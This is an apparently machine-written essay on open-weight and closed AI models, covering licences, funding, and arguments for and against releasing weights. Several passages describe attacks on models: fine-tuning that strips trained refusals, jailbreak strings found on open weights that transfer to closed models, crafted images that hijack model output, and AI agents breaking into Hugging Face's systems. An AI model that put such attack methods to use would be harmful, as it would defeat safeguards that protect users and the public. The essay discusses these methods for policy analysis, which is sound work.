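# Open and closed AI models, and how investors and funders affect the balance

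## What open and closed mean, and who pays for AI models

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from its weights, a very large set of numbers learned in training. The organisations that train models are called developers. Some publish a model's weights so that anyone can download, run and change the model, which is then called open-weight. Others keep the weights on their own servers and let people use the model through an app or a paid connection. These models are called closed. Companies, governments and researchers have argued since at least 2019 over which practice is better for society. The argument is partly about safety and power and partly about money, because a leading model costs a great deal to train and a developer that gives the weights away has fewer ways to earn the money back.

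### Training, running and fine-tuning

Most of the dispute concerns large language models, which read and write text. A model's weights start out random. Training software feeds the model text split into tokens, each about the length of a short word, and has it predict each next token. After every batch of predictions, the software adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. The predictions improve over trillions of tokens, which thousands of specialised chips take weeks or months to process. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and decline certain requests.

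Trained refusals of this kind are one of the safeguards, or measures against misuse, that developers rely on. They are part of the weights, so every copy of the weights includes them. Other safeguards work outside the model, so someone who downloads the weights does not get them. For example, software on the developer's servers screens requests and replies, and staff close the accounts of people who abuse the service.

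Running a finished model means passing a request through the weights to compute a reply, one token at a time. Every reply uses computing time, so costs grow with use. The machine also has to hold the weights in fast memory. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo, announced on 1 December (Amazon, 2026), has 1.1 trillion weights, which fill 2.2 terabytes at two bytes each. The most compressed version listed in TrustList's *Ergo*, an entry in a software directory, takes up 626 gigabytes. A B200, one of Nvidia's data-centre chips, holds at most 192 gigabytes, so that version needs four of them. Only people who can buy or rent a powerful server can therefore run the largest models themselves. Everyone else can pay an inference provider, a company that runs models, often open-weight ones, for customers. Many smaller open-weight models fit on a laptop or a phone.

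Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a much smaller set of examples, to change or specialise what it does. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its own discharge letters so that it writes in the same style. Fine-tuning takes a small fraction of the computing power used in the original training. It can also undo behaviour that the developer built in, such as refusing certain requests.

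### Six degrees of openness

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, classes a model as open if its weights are available and closed if they are not, but the degree of openness clearly varies within both groups. Models that a developer uses only internally fall below the first of the six steps described here.

An app gives outsiders the least access to a model. They can only send it requests in the forms the product allows. The developer sees every request, can replace the model overnight, and can close an account or the whole service. ChatGPT began this way in November 2022, and OpenAI did not offer an API to the model behind it until March 2023. Few developers of language models now offer only an app, but this is normal for other kinds of AI. For example, Waymo's passengers can order a ride on a phone but have no other access to the model that drives its robotaxis.

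An API is a paid connection through which software sends requests to a model run by someone else. Outsiders can use it to build products on the model, usually paying per token. When Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, opened its API for the model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it charged $2 per million tokens sent and $10 per million received (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The developer still holds the weights. It can screen the traffic, raise the price, refuse customers or whole countries, and retire a model on which other companies have built their products. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the highest-scoring closed model at the start of December 2026, is offered this way.

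Some developers also sell fine-tuning through the API, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1, which it released in 2025. The customer uploads examples, the developer runs the training on its own servers, and the customer then sends requests to a private version of the model. The customer can customise the model this way, but only as far as the developer allows. According to CSET, the developer of a closed model prohibits, mediates or oversees any change to it. The developer can reject the examples, test the altered version or delete it.

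Publishing the weights permanently ends that kind of control, whatever the licence. Outsiders can run the model on their own computers, fine-tune it without asking permission, and keep using it after the developer stops supporting it. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists one benefit as giving users a dependable base that no provider can change or withdraw. It also says the developer permanently loses the ability to detect and disrupt misuse, improve safeguards as people find holes in them, control who has access, and take the model back. Much of the disagreement over open weights is about whether the benefits to users outweigh these losses.

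What the developer keeps is a legal claim. Weights normally come with a licence, a contract that sets the terms of use, and many developers write restrictive ones. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a Harvard guest lecture by a researcher who helped build the fully open Olmo models, sorted the restrictions into three groups:

- Revenue gates require a separate agreement from companies above a certain size. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3, its flagship of July 2026, has a gate at $20 million for businesses that sell access to the model.
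- Branding rules require a product to show where its model came from. The licence of Meta's Llama 4 demands the words "Built with Llama".
- Use restrictions forbid listed purposes. Google's terms for its first three generations of Gemma models even reserved a right to restrict use remotely, which the company dropped with Gemma 4.

Kimi K3 therefore sits on the fourth step, weights under a restrictive licence. How much such a licence restrains people depends on who they are. Lambert pointed out that most of these terms have never been tested in court and that the branding rules have had little lasting effect. A cloud company with lawyers and a reputation will probably sign the agreement, but a fraudster running a copy at home can ignore it. Licence conditions therefore serve mainly to divide up revenue and do little to prevent misuse.

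A permissive licence drops nearly all of this. The most common ones, MIT and Apache 2.0, were written for ordinary software and let anyone use, modify, sell and redistribute the material if they keep the notice attached. In 2025 the Linux Foundation introduced a third, OpenMDW, which covers weights, data and code together. OpenMDW (2026) reported that Nvidia would adopt it for several families of models. Under such terms, a rival can host the model and charge less than the developer's own API. Rivals can do this with GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Zhipu released under the MIT licence in June 2026. The developer can still change the terms for later versions. In August Zhipu released GLM-5.3 under a custom licence that requires a security review above a $10 billion threshold, but the copies of GLM-5.2 already in circulation remain under the MIT licence.

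The Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* reported that about half of the models examined had no licence for their weights, which leaves users unsure what they may do with them. The law is also unsettled, because courts have not yet decided whether copyright covers weights.

The last step is a full release, which includes the weights, the code, and enough information about the data for others to study and rebuild the model. The American non-profit Ai2 released Olmo 3 this way in November 2025. Outsiders can do things with a fully open model that weights alone do not allow. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) describes how researchers inserted new facts into the training data of a model in the Olmo family and tracked when it memorised and forgot them. The developer of a fully open model has no secrets left to sell, so its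 only remaining advantages are its expertise and reputation.

A single ladder is a simplification. In *Unbundling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma argue that a matrix fits better, because data, code, documentation and other components can each be more or less open independently. Nvidia's Nemotron models support this view. Nvidia releases much of their training data but not all of it, so they fall between the last two steps of the ladder. The ladder is still more useful for questions of control, because a developer loses the most control at a single step, when it releases the weights.

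The same model can also occupy several steps, either at once or one after another. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro only through its API from 23 October 2026, then published the weights on 4 November. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, runs its models as a hosted service and also publishes weights, mostly under the MIT licence. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reported that a policy DeepSeek adopted on 3 December requires separate approval for the two channels. Liu (2026) described the process in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. DeepSeek tests every model it means to publish with the server-side safeguards switched off, since downloaders will not have them. It then compares the model with others in four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, manipulation, and loss of control. DeepSeek can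 release a model weaker than the best existing open-weight model after ordinary safety tests. A model that matches or beats the best open-weight model needs further analysis and a committee's approval. If a model matches the leading closed models, DeepSeek can release it only if the tests show an ample margin below the company's risk limits. DeepSeek judges its own compliance, so the policy is more a statement of intent than a constraint.

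### What counts as open source AI

Journalists and companies often call any open-weight model "open source". The Open Source Initiative (OSI) disputes this usage. The OSI is a non-profit, supported by members and sponsors, that has maintained the standard definition of open source software since 1998. In October 2024 it published version 1.0 of an Open Source AI Definition. To qualify, a system must come with four freedoms: to use it for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. Because nobody can exercise these freedoms on a bare file of numbers, the definition also requires three components:

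- the parameters, meaning the weights and other settings;
- the complete code used to train and run the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data;
- "data information", detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system".

The third requirement caused the most argument while the OSI was drafting the text. It does not require developers to share all their training data. The OSI's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* divides training data into four classes. Developers must share data that they may legally pass on. For data that is on the public web, or that others can get from a third party, even for a fee, they must disclose what it is and where to get it. They must describe data that they cannot share, such as medical records, in enough detail that a hospital, for example, could assemble an equivalent set from its own patients.

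Critics answer that no one can fully reproduce or audit a model without all the data, and Lambert's lecture defines open source as weights plus training data and code. The OSI replies that a stricter rule would confine open source AI to a tiny niche trained only on freely shareable material, while closed developers kept training on everything. Both points hold, but for different goals. A scientist tracing an odd answer back to its source needs the actual documents, while a company building its own variant can mostly manage with the recipe.

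Few models pass even the milder test. When volunteers tried out the definition, five models passed: Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked required components or had incompatible legal terms. The OSI stresses that these results are not certifications, and all these models are now old, but newer releases also fall short. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe the definition requires. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, campaigns for open AI, so it had no motive to understate how open these releases are.

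The label "open source" has legal consequences. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes how the European Union's AI Act exempts open source models from some disclosure duties but denies the exemption to products that make money. Singapore's framework expects developers to release everything needed to retrain a model from scratch. Developers prefer a looser definition that includes models whose weights carry commercial restrictions, because it lets more of them claim both the exemption and the goodwill.

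### From GPT-2 to the releases of 2026

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but published only its smallest version, citing the risk of misuse. It released larger versions over the following months and the full weights in November, an early and much-discussed case of staged release. On 24 February 2023 Meta released the weights of LLaMA to approved researchers, and within about a week they had leaked to the public. Llama 2 followed in July under a licence that allowed most commercial use, and the French company Mistral published its first model that September. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, under the MIT licence. In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models*, a commentary on the OECD's AI policy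 site, called this a significant shift for a company that had championed closed models. Chinese developers released a series of models in 2026: Zhipu's GLM-5 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 in February, GLM-5.2 in June, Kimi K3 in July, GLM-5.3 in August and Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), a closed model had reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's level 64 days earlier. By August 2026, according to Mozilla, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, had open weights, and Chinese developers had built seven of the eight. American companies also released open weights in 2026, including Meta, after changes of policy, and Amazon, which released Ergo on 1 December.

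### The kinds of money behind a model

Customers cover part of the cost of AI models, but a much smaller part for open-weight models. According to Mozilla figures cited in the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, open models account for 20% of usage, measured in tokens, but 4% of revenue. Low prices explain some of the gap, and people who run a downloaded model on their own machines usually pay the developer nothing. Developers of both open and closed models must also pay to train a model before it has any customers, so most need a funder. A company's cost of capital is what it must offer in return for funding, and it varies a good deal by type of funder.

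Venture funds buy shares in young companies that have yet to make a profit. Most of a fund's money comes from its limited partners, which are institutions such as pension funds, university endowments and insurers. They commit the money for about ten years and let the fund's managers choose the companies. The managers typically take around 2% of the fund each year and a fifth of the profits. Limited partners expect clearly higher returns than the stock market would give them, because they cannot easily withdraw their money and may lose it. Suppose a $500 million fund aims to return three times that sum. If it owns 10% of a company that sells for $5 billion, it gets back $500 million, a third of its target. It needs several sales or stock market listings of that size within the ten years, because many of its other companies will return little. A developer that takes venture money therefore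 accepts pressure to grow fast, whether its weights are open or closed.

A fund also holds shares in many companies that buy AI instead of making it. Lambert gives this as one reason investors support open models, because cheap and freely available models protect the rest of the portfolio.

Strategic investors are companies that invest partly to raise demand for their own products, such as chips or cloud services. Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019, and OpenAI agreed to run its work on Microsoft's cloud. Such an investor can profit both from a rise in the value of its shares and from the developer's spending on its products, so it may accept terms that a purely financial investor would refuse. In exchange, it usually wants benefits such as early access to the models or a commitment to buy computing power.

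Public shareholders own shares that trade on a stock exchange. Anyone with savings in an index fund is probably one of them, and so helps pay for models at Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Alibaba. These companies fund training from the income of much larger businesses. Zhipu and MiniMax, specialised developers known for open-weight models, also listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Public shareholders expect a rising share price or dividends. They can sell on any trading day instead of waiting for an exit as a venture fund does. They judge a company on the accounts it must publish regularly. A large listed company can release a model that earns nothing directly if its managers can persuade shareholders that the release helps another part of the business.

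Grants come from foundations, wealthy individuals and public research agencies. The funder doesn't get the money back but expects a result, such as a published model, a dataset, a paper, or work that no company would pay for. Ai2, the developer of Olmo, began with money from Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft. Because grants require no financial return, they suit full release, which leaves the developer little to sell. But grants are limited in size and usually run for only a few years, and a developer that wants to train another model has to apply again.

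State funding overlaps with grants but takes more forms. A government can give money or time on public supercomputers, sign purchase contracts, or buy shares. In Switzerland, a public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and, as Mozilla reports, released the weights, data and training code. States tend to want benefits that do not appear in a developer's accounts, such as domestic skills, models in the national languages, or independence from foreign suppliers. A state that invests through a sovereign wealth fund, as Abu Dhabi does through its technology investor MGX, also wants a financial return.

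## The case for releasing model weights

Supporters of open weights make their fullest case in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter to American policymakers dated 24 July. Microsoft led the effort, and 235 companies and organisations had signed by early August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traced the letter to the debut of Kimi K3, which came close to the leading American models. Some officials in Washington were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models, and Willison read the letter as an attempt to prevent restrictions.

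Many of the signatories earn more if open-weight models spread. Microsoft and Amazon rent out servers that run them, Nvidia sells the chips, and the venture funds on the list own shares in companies that buy AI. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* described an industry dividing along these lines, but some companies don't fit this pattern. Google and OpenAI signed within days even though they sell mostly closed models, while Anthropic, which also sells closed models, did not.

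### Access and rivalry

The signatories first argue that releasing weights widens access, because others do not have to pay to train the model themselves. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and communities in low-resource regions risk missing AI's benefits if they cannot build on existing models. The signatories add that organisations can save money by using the largest models only for hard problems and small, specialised ones for everything else.

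*Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026) describes a small open-weight model that was fine-tuned to extract facts from radiology reports and matched a leading hosted model at this task. The work fitted on a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. The result covers one narrow task, but the signatories have this kind of work in mind for small models.

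One argument for releasing model weights is that it increases competition among suppliers. If the licence lets rivals host the model, inference providers have to compete on price, speed and reliability. A customer unhappy with one provider can take the same model to another, or run it on its own machines. Hrant Kostanyan, who works for Reflection, an American developer of open-weight models, makes this case in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026). He cites an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, that three providers handle roughly 88% of American enterprises' API use. He argues that this concentration lets a few firms set prices and terms for everyone who builds on their models.

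Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan had a choice of suppliers when it built an AI system for its staff. Its server could run three open-weight models from competing Chinese developers: Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V3.2. The hospital's team compared their scores on Japanese medical exams, their licences and how many requests each could handle at once. They chose Kimi K2.6, the only one that could read images.

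### Control over data and costs

No closed model available only through an outside API could have competed for the Hokkaido contract, because the hospital processes patient data inside a closed network and staff cannot send it to an outside server. In *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents*, Enda, Saito and colleagues (2026) describe putting the model and its tools on a single machine with eight Nvidia chips inside that network, where it has run since 14 September 2026. The model can search hospital manuals, read scanned forms and produce charts. It correctly answered 97% of 180 questions about hospital documents when it could search the documents itself, and 11% when it had no documents.

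The developers wrote those questions and have not yet measured whether the system saves doctors time. It also cannot read the patient record system directly, so staff have to export files to it. But the hospital has shown that a very large open-weight model can work where an outside API cannot.

An organisation that runs a model on its own server pays no fee per request, and no provider can change or withdraw the model. But it pays for the hardware whether or not anyone uses it. *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model*, a survey at a German university hospital, lists the burdens as hardware, engineering and energy, and concludes that a single hospital cannot match the infrastructure of a company like OpenAI. Running a large model locally therefore makes most financial sense for organisations with heavy, steady use, though others may still do it for privacy.

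Keeping data private on a local model also takes work. Nowak, Laß and colleagues (2026), in *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology*, caution that a wrong setting or a flaw in the supporting software can leak data. At University Hospital Bonn, they blocked external connections and wrote automatic tests to check the blocks held. Management, the works council and the officers for data protection, information security and compliance had to agree before the model could process records with patients' names. The hospital, which has over 10,000 employees, now offers open-weight models as an official service.

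### Research that needs the weights

The signatories also expect better scrutiny of open-weight models, because many researchers can examine their behaviour, look for weaknesses and develop safeguards. In a CSET report, *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) tested part of this idea by looking at what researchers do with weights. They reviewed about 550 papers that mentioned one of eight open-weight model families and found that 258 required the weights in some way. In about 200 papers that mentioned closed models, researchers had used those models almost exclusively for prompting, which means sending requests and studying the replies.

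| Use | What researchers do with the model | Possible through a closed API? | Share of the 258 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Train it further for a task or subject | To a limited extent | 67% |
| Examination | Study its weights and internal computations | To a limited extent | 27% |
| Compression | Shrink it to run on cheaper hardware | No | 27% |
| Modification | Alter its workings, for example to handle longer texts | No | 16% |
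| Continued pretraining | Train it on a large new body of text | No | 8% |
| Combination | Merge it with other models | No | 8% |
| Hardware benchmarking | Measure how it runs on particular chips | No | 1% |
| Prompting | Send requests and study the replies | Yes | Not counted |

Many papers used a model in several ways, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Closed models are quite restricted even where an API allows some fine-tuning. OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted a training file of at most 512 megabytes, offered a handful of settings and reported a few measures of progress. Researchers could not see what had changed inside the model.

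Some of this research bears directly on safety. A team in Singapore identified several layers in Llama 2 and Mistral models that were critical for safety, and edited them to make the models more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past safeguards. Another group used its knowledge of a model's internals to craft images that controlled the model's output more than 80% of the time, exposing a danger for any system that reads images from strangers. Researchers at closed developers also use open weights. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a team from Anthropic and its fellowship programme had AI agents retrain small open models to reduce ten faults, including deception and sycophancy.

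The CSET percentages do not show how much research depends on open weights, because Miller and colleagues excluded papers that only prompted a model. They also point out that the most capable models have been closed since GPT-2, so outsiders studying the frontier can mostly only prompt those models. None of the eight families came with its training data, so researchers could not run the kind of experiment that Olmo's open data allowed. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), open weights also let testers attack a model with the same public tools that a real attacker would use.

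### Single points of failure

If many organisations depend on a few closed models, one decision or fault can affect all of them. This happened on 12 June 2026, when the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, which the company considered minor. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic planned to start restoring access the next day, according to a notice that Willison (2026) reproduced.

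Customers could still switch to Anthropic's other models, but a company with downloaded weights would have had no interruption. A government can forbid a company to use downloaded weights, but it can't switch them off remotely.

In a second case, in July, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, which also signed the letter. The company's staff first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with closed models, which they accessed through APIs. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and the filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. Fortune (2026) reported that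 the closed models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that the attacking agents ran on OpenAI's models.

Supporters of open weights now cite this incident often, and sometimes exaggerate it. Hugging Face described using GLM-5.2 to reconstruct what the attackers had done, but Kostanyan writes that the company used it to deter the attack. Hugging Face also wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Closed developers could fix much of the problem by giving vetted security teams looser filters. Until they do, a defender with a capable model on its own servers has an advantage.

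Kostanyan compares dependence on a few closed models to growing a single variety of maize, which one blight can wipe out. Open weights carry the same risk if thousands of organisations run copies of one model, because the copies share its flaws and nobody can update them all. Open weights therefore reduce this risk only if they add to the variety of models in use.

### The analogy with open-source software

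The signatories open their letter with the history of open-source software. They write that its pioneers in the 1980s challenged the belief that software would advance only under companies' tight control, and that open-source code now supports most of the internet. They present AI as a similar choice.

The best-known estimate of the value of open-source software comes from the economists Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou (summarised in Wladawsky-Berger, 2024). They identified widely used packages from a census of the components inside companies' software and from scans of nearly nine million websites. For each package, they counted the lines of code, estimated the hours needed to write them and priced those hours at global wages. They estimated that writing every package once would cost about $4.15 billion. If open source did not exist and every firm had to write each package it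 used, the total would be $8.8 trillion, or between $2.6 trillion and $13.2 trillion depending on the assumptions. Firms spent about $3.4 trillion on software in 2020, so they would have needed to spend roughly 3.5 times as much.

The larger figure depends on an unlikely scenario in which firms without open source would write all the software themselves. Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"*, objects that they would mostly buy it. In an appendix, the economists modeled that alternative by assuming that one firm would rewrite each package and sell it, and got $177 million. That seems too low, since it is far less than the cost of writing the software once. The two figures differ by a factor of about 50,000, so the estimate is weak support for any precise claim about value. The Linux Foundation, which sponsored the study, also signed the July letter. Whitacre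 worked for a software company, Sentry, at the time of his critique.

Whitacre's objection is even stronger for AI models. A hospital that could not download a model would probably pay for an API or do without, rather than spend hundreds of millions of dollars training its own. The value of a release is therefore closer to what users save compared with using an API, plus the value of work that an API does not allow, such as Hokkaido's.

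The analogy with open-source software is weakest on security. When published code has a bug, a programmer can read the faulty lines, see why they fail, and write and test a fix that other users then install. A model's weights are billions of numbers, and a reader cannot search them for the rule that produces a bad answer. *What are open-weights AI models?*, an explainer, likens weights to a compiled binary, the form of a program that a computer can run but people can barely read. Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, had already told the American government that open weights bring some of the benefits of open-source software, with important distinctions.

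Researchers can still repair a model, but with less certainty. They can fine-tune it on better examples or edit its layers, as the Singapore team did, then test whether the fault is gone. These changes can have side effects. Miller and colleagues describe an experiment in which even minor edits to one layer led to unsafe answers on subjects including biotechnology and finance.

Users also differ in whether they want a repair. The owner of a web server wants the latest security patch because an unpatched flaw puts their own machine at risk, but a fraudster who uses a model to write scam emails has no reason to replace it with a version that refuses.

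The analogy works better for the software around a model, such as the program that logs an AI agent's actions and gives it tools and permissions. People can read and patch that software like any other code. In July, Nvidia and its partners launched a group through which they promise to share more of it, according to NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*. But a developer can publish this code and still keep its weights private, so the benefits of sharing the code are not a reason to release weights.

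### A modest claim and a strong one

The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". They write that developers cannot control the weights after release, and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard is reasonable for a product its maker can recall, but harm from open weights may become apparent only after release, when the weights cannot be recalled. Kostanyan suggests judging a release by its marginal risk instead, which a developer can at least try to estimate beforehand.

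The letter contains a modest claim, that governments should not ban open weights, and a strong one, that openness makes AI safer. The arguments about access, rivalry and control are enough to support the modest claim for most models, even if openness does not make AI safer. Many people outside the coalition accept the modest claim. The American Action Forum, a think tank, wants policymakers to manage risks based on evidence and to value both open and closed models. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also opposes a blanket ban and agrees with the signatories about access, rivalry and control, though not about safety. The modest claim is compatible with mandatory testing, and even with keeping a few especially dangerous models closed.

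The strong claim needs more evidence. The signatories write that openness may be "one of the most important paths to AI safety and security", and Nvidia's alliance wants regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". For the claim to be true, outsiders have to find flaws, someone has to work out how to fix them, and the fixes have to reach the copies people use. The research Miller and colleagues collected is good evidence that outsiders find flaws and sometimes fix them. What outsiders learn can also make other models safer, including closed ones, which is probably the best argument for the strong claim. But people who prefer an unsafe copy can keep using it without the fixes.

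Safety researchers who value open weights are more cautious than the signatories. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) credits open-weight models with spreading power and enabling safety research, but calls managing their risks "fundamentally challenging". It says that releasing the weights of some models might enable serious misuse, while keeping others closed might concentrate a great deal of power. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, agree that open weights allow more open research and testing. But they list 16 unsolved technical problems in making such models safe, and find little research so far on safety tools designed for them.

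## The case for restricting the most capable models

Most people who want to restrict the strongest AI models accept that open weights have real benefits. Their main worry is that a developer cannot take back weights it has published, while one that has waited too long can still publish at any time. If a released model turns out to be dangerous, people can go on using it indefinitely.

Even developers with a commercial interest in open weights accept that release is irreversible. Zhipu (Z.ai) wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. They sort models into green, yellow and red zones by risk, and recommend suspending the release of any model in the red zone. If a model moves into the red zone after release, the developer can no longer act on it, and society has to rely on other defences. *A Safe Path to Open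 Weights*, by Thinking Machines, an American developer of open-weight models, makes the same point about irreversibility.

The shutdown of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June shows the advantage of being able to withdraw a model, though supporters of open weights cite it as a danger of closed models. The models were offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. If the flaw had been serious, the shutdown would have contained it, whereas Zhipu could not have withdrawn GLM-5.2 because its weights are public.

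Delaying a model's release is worthwhile when the expected harm it prevents exceeds the benefits users lose by waiting. Suppose a developer sees a 2% chance that its new model would help someone cause $100 billion of damage, and six months of testing would settle the question. The expected damage from releasing the model now is $2 billion. If users would gain $500 million from having it six months sooner, the developer should wait. This holds only if the tests reveal whether the model is dangerous and no one else releases an equally capable model in the meantime. Otherwise, users lose six months of benefits and the danger is the same.

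Delaying a release can also do permanent harm. A patient whom an open-weight model might have helped this year may not benefit from its release next year, and a company with sole control of a powerful model can use the delay to entrench itself. The argument from irreversibility is therefore strongest for models that could do very great harm, and weak for most models.

### Openness and the race to build AI

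Keeping research private might also give a leading developer time to be careful. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom examined this idea in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), which separates the near-term effects of openness from the long-term ones. He used "openness" to mean promptly publishing code, algorithms and scientific ideas, so his argument applies only indirectly to releasing model weights.

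Bostrom thought almost any increase in openness was desirable in the short run, because many people can use the same code at once and sharing it costs little. He thought the medium-run effects were less clear. A single developer that chose to share its research would probably speed up progress, but a rule that forced every developer to share might slow it, because companies would earn less from their discoveries and might spend less on research.

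Looking at the long run, Bostrom asked how openness would affect whether AI systems at or above human level do what their designers intend, and whether the people who control them serve the common good. He expected openness to speed up development only modestly, and was more concerned that it would make the race between developers closer. If all developers have the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, and more of them can reach the front.

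The leader in a close race cannot easily stop. Bostrom imagined a system that needs six months of safety work after everything else is finished. A team that does the work may lose its lead to a less careful rival. Adding a safety measure that makes the system much slower could also lose it the lead. With enough rivals, at least one will probably go ahead without adequate safeguards. If each of *n* developers has an independent chance *q* of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For an illustrative *q* of 10%, this is 27% with three developers and 88% with twenty.

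Bostrom also saw long-term advantages in openness. It makes a small group less likely to capture all the benefits of advanced AI, and it lets outsiders correct a team that has fooled itself about safety. He was sceptical, though, that many competing AI systems would keep each other in check, since systems built from shared code might all have the same flaw.

The balance between these effects depends partly on whose interests count. Someone who gives priority to people alive today has a strong reason to want faster progress, because almost 1% of them die each year. Someone who gives future generations equal weight will care more about avoiding a catastrophe that ends or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, and therefore about how close the race is.

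Bostrom suggested that a project could start open and close later, when the race becomes critical. But he noted that if a developer can close whenever it likes, its current openness is not a credible promise to share future benefits. He called all his conclusions tentative.

The argument is somewhat weaker for weights than for algorithms. A rival that downloads a model gets a strong starting point, but not the data, training code or chips needed to build a better one. Keeping weights private has also not given the leading developers much room to slow down. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, described the field as being in an extremely intense commercial and geopolitical race. He runs Google DeepMind, whose strongest models are closed, and his main American rivals keep theirs closed too. Restricting weights might help a leader that wanted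 to pause, but it does not create the conditions for a pause by itself.

### Other ways to get the benefits

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued that some highly capable models would soon be too risky to release, "at least initially", but did not claim that any existing model was. The team, mostly from universities and research institutes, was concerned with models that perform a broad range of mental tasks, often as well as a person or better. Few people would support restriction if it meant losing all the benefits of openness, so the team also looked for less risky ways to provide those benefits.

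Seger and colleagues' case depends on whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. They expected it to favour defenders for ordinary software but attackers for highly capable AI models, whose flaws are harder to fix. They also argued that releasing one model can make other developers' models less secure. Researchers had used the weights of two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, to find strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests. The same method worked against GPT-4, Bard and Claude, whose weights were private. Seger and colleagues still called their conclusion tentative, because the balance varies from one model and use to another.

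They proposed substitutes for each benefit, and were frank that none replaces open weights completely.

| Benefit of open weights | Proposed substitutes | Main shortcoming |
|---|---|---|
| Outside checks on safety | Staged release through an API, independent audits, rewards for people who report faults | Developers may choose friendly auditors |
| New uses and customised versions | Plug-ins, or downloads for vetted customers with a hidden fingerprint in each copy | A customer may leak the weights |
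| Safety research | A special API that gives researchers deeper access | The developer's permissions can determine what researchers study |
| Wider control over AI | Citizens' assemblies, publicly chosen oversight boards, regulation | People get a say but not a model of their own |

Staged release would also test whether people would misuse a model's open weights. A developer offers successively stronger versions through an API and watches how people use them. If it has to add many safeguards between versions, that is good evidence that people would misuse the open weights, because they could remove those safeguards. Rewards for reporting faults have a weaker record. OpenAI offered $20,000 in API prizes for reports of problems with ChatGPT and received more than 1,500 submissions, but these revealed few safety problems that its own testers had missed.

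The substitutes suit some users much better than others. Hokkaido University Hospital, which runs Kimi K2.6 on its own server, could probably pass a customer check and download a restricted model, but a student or a volunteer project might not. Interpretability researchers, who study a model's internal workings, need nearly full access to its weights. A later proposal, *Position* (2025), would serve them at lower risk by requiring leading developers to publish small counterparts of their largest models after a set delay. Researchers could then study how the larger models work without having them, as long as findings from the small ones carry over.

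Weights shared through vetted downloads may also leak. LLaMA's weights leaked in 2023 after a release to approved researchers. Seger and colleagues expected leaks to be frequent, because weight files were usually smaller than 256 gigabytes and easy to share without a trace. Today's largest models are bigger, but copying a 2.2-terabyte file over a one-gigabit connection still takes only about five hours.

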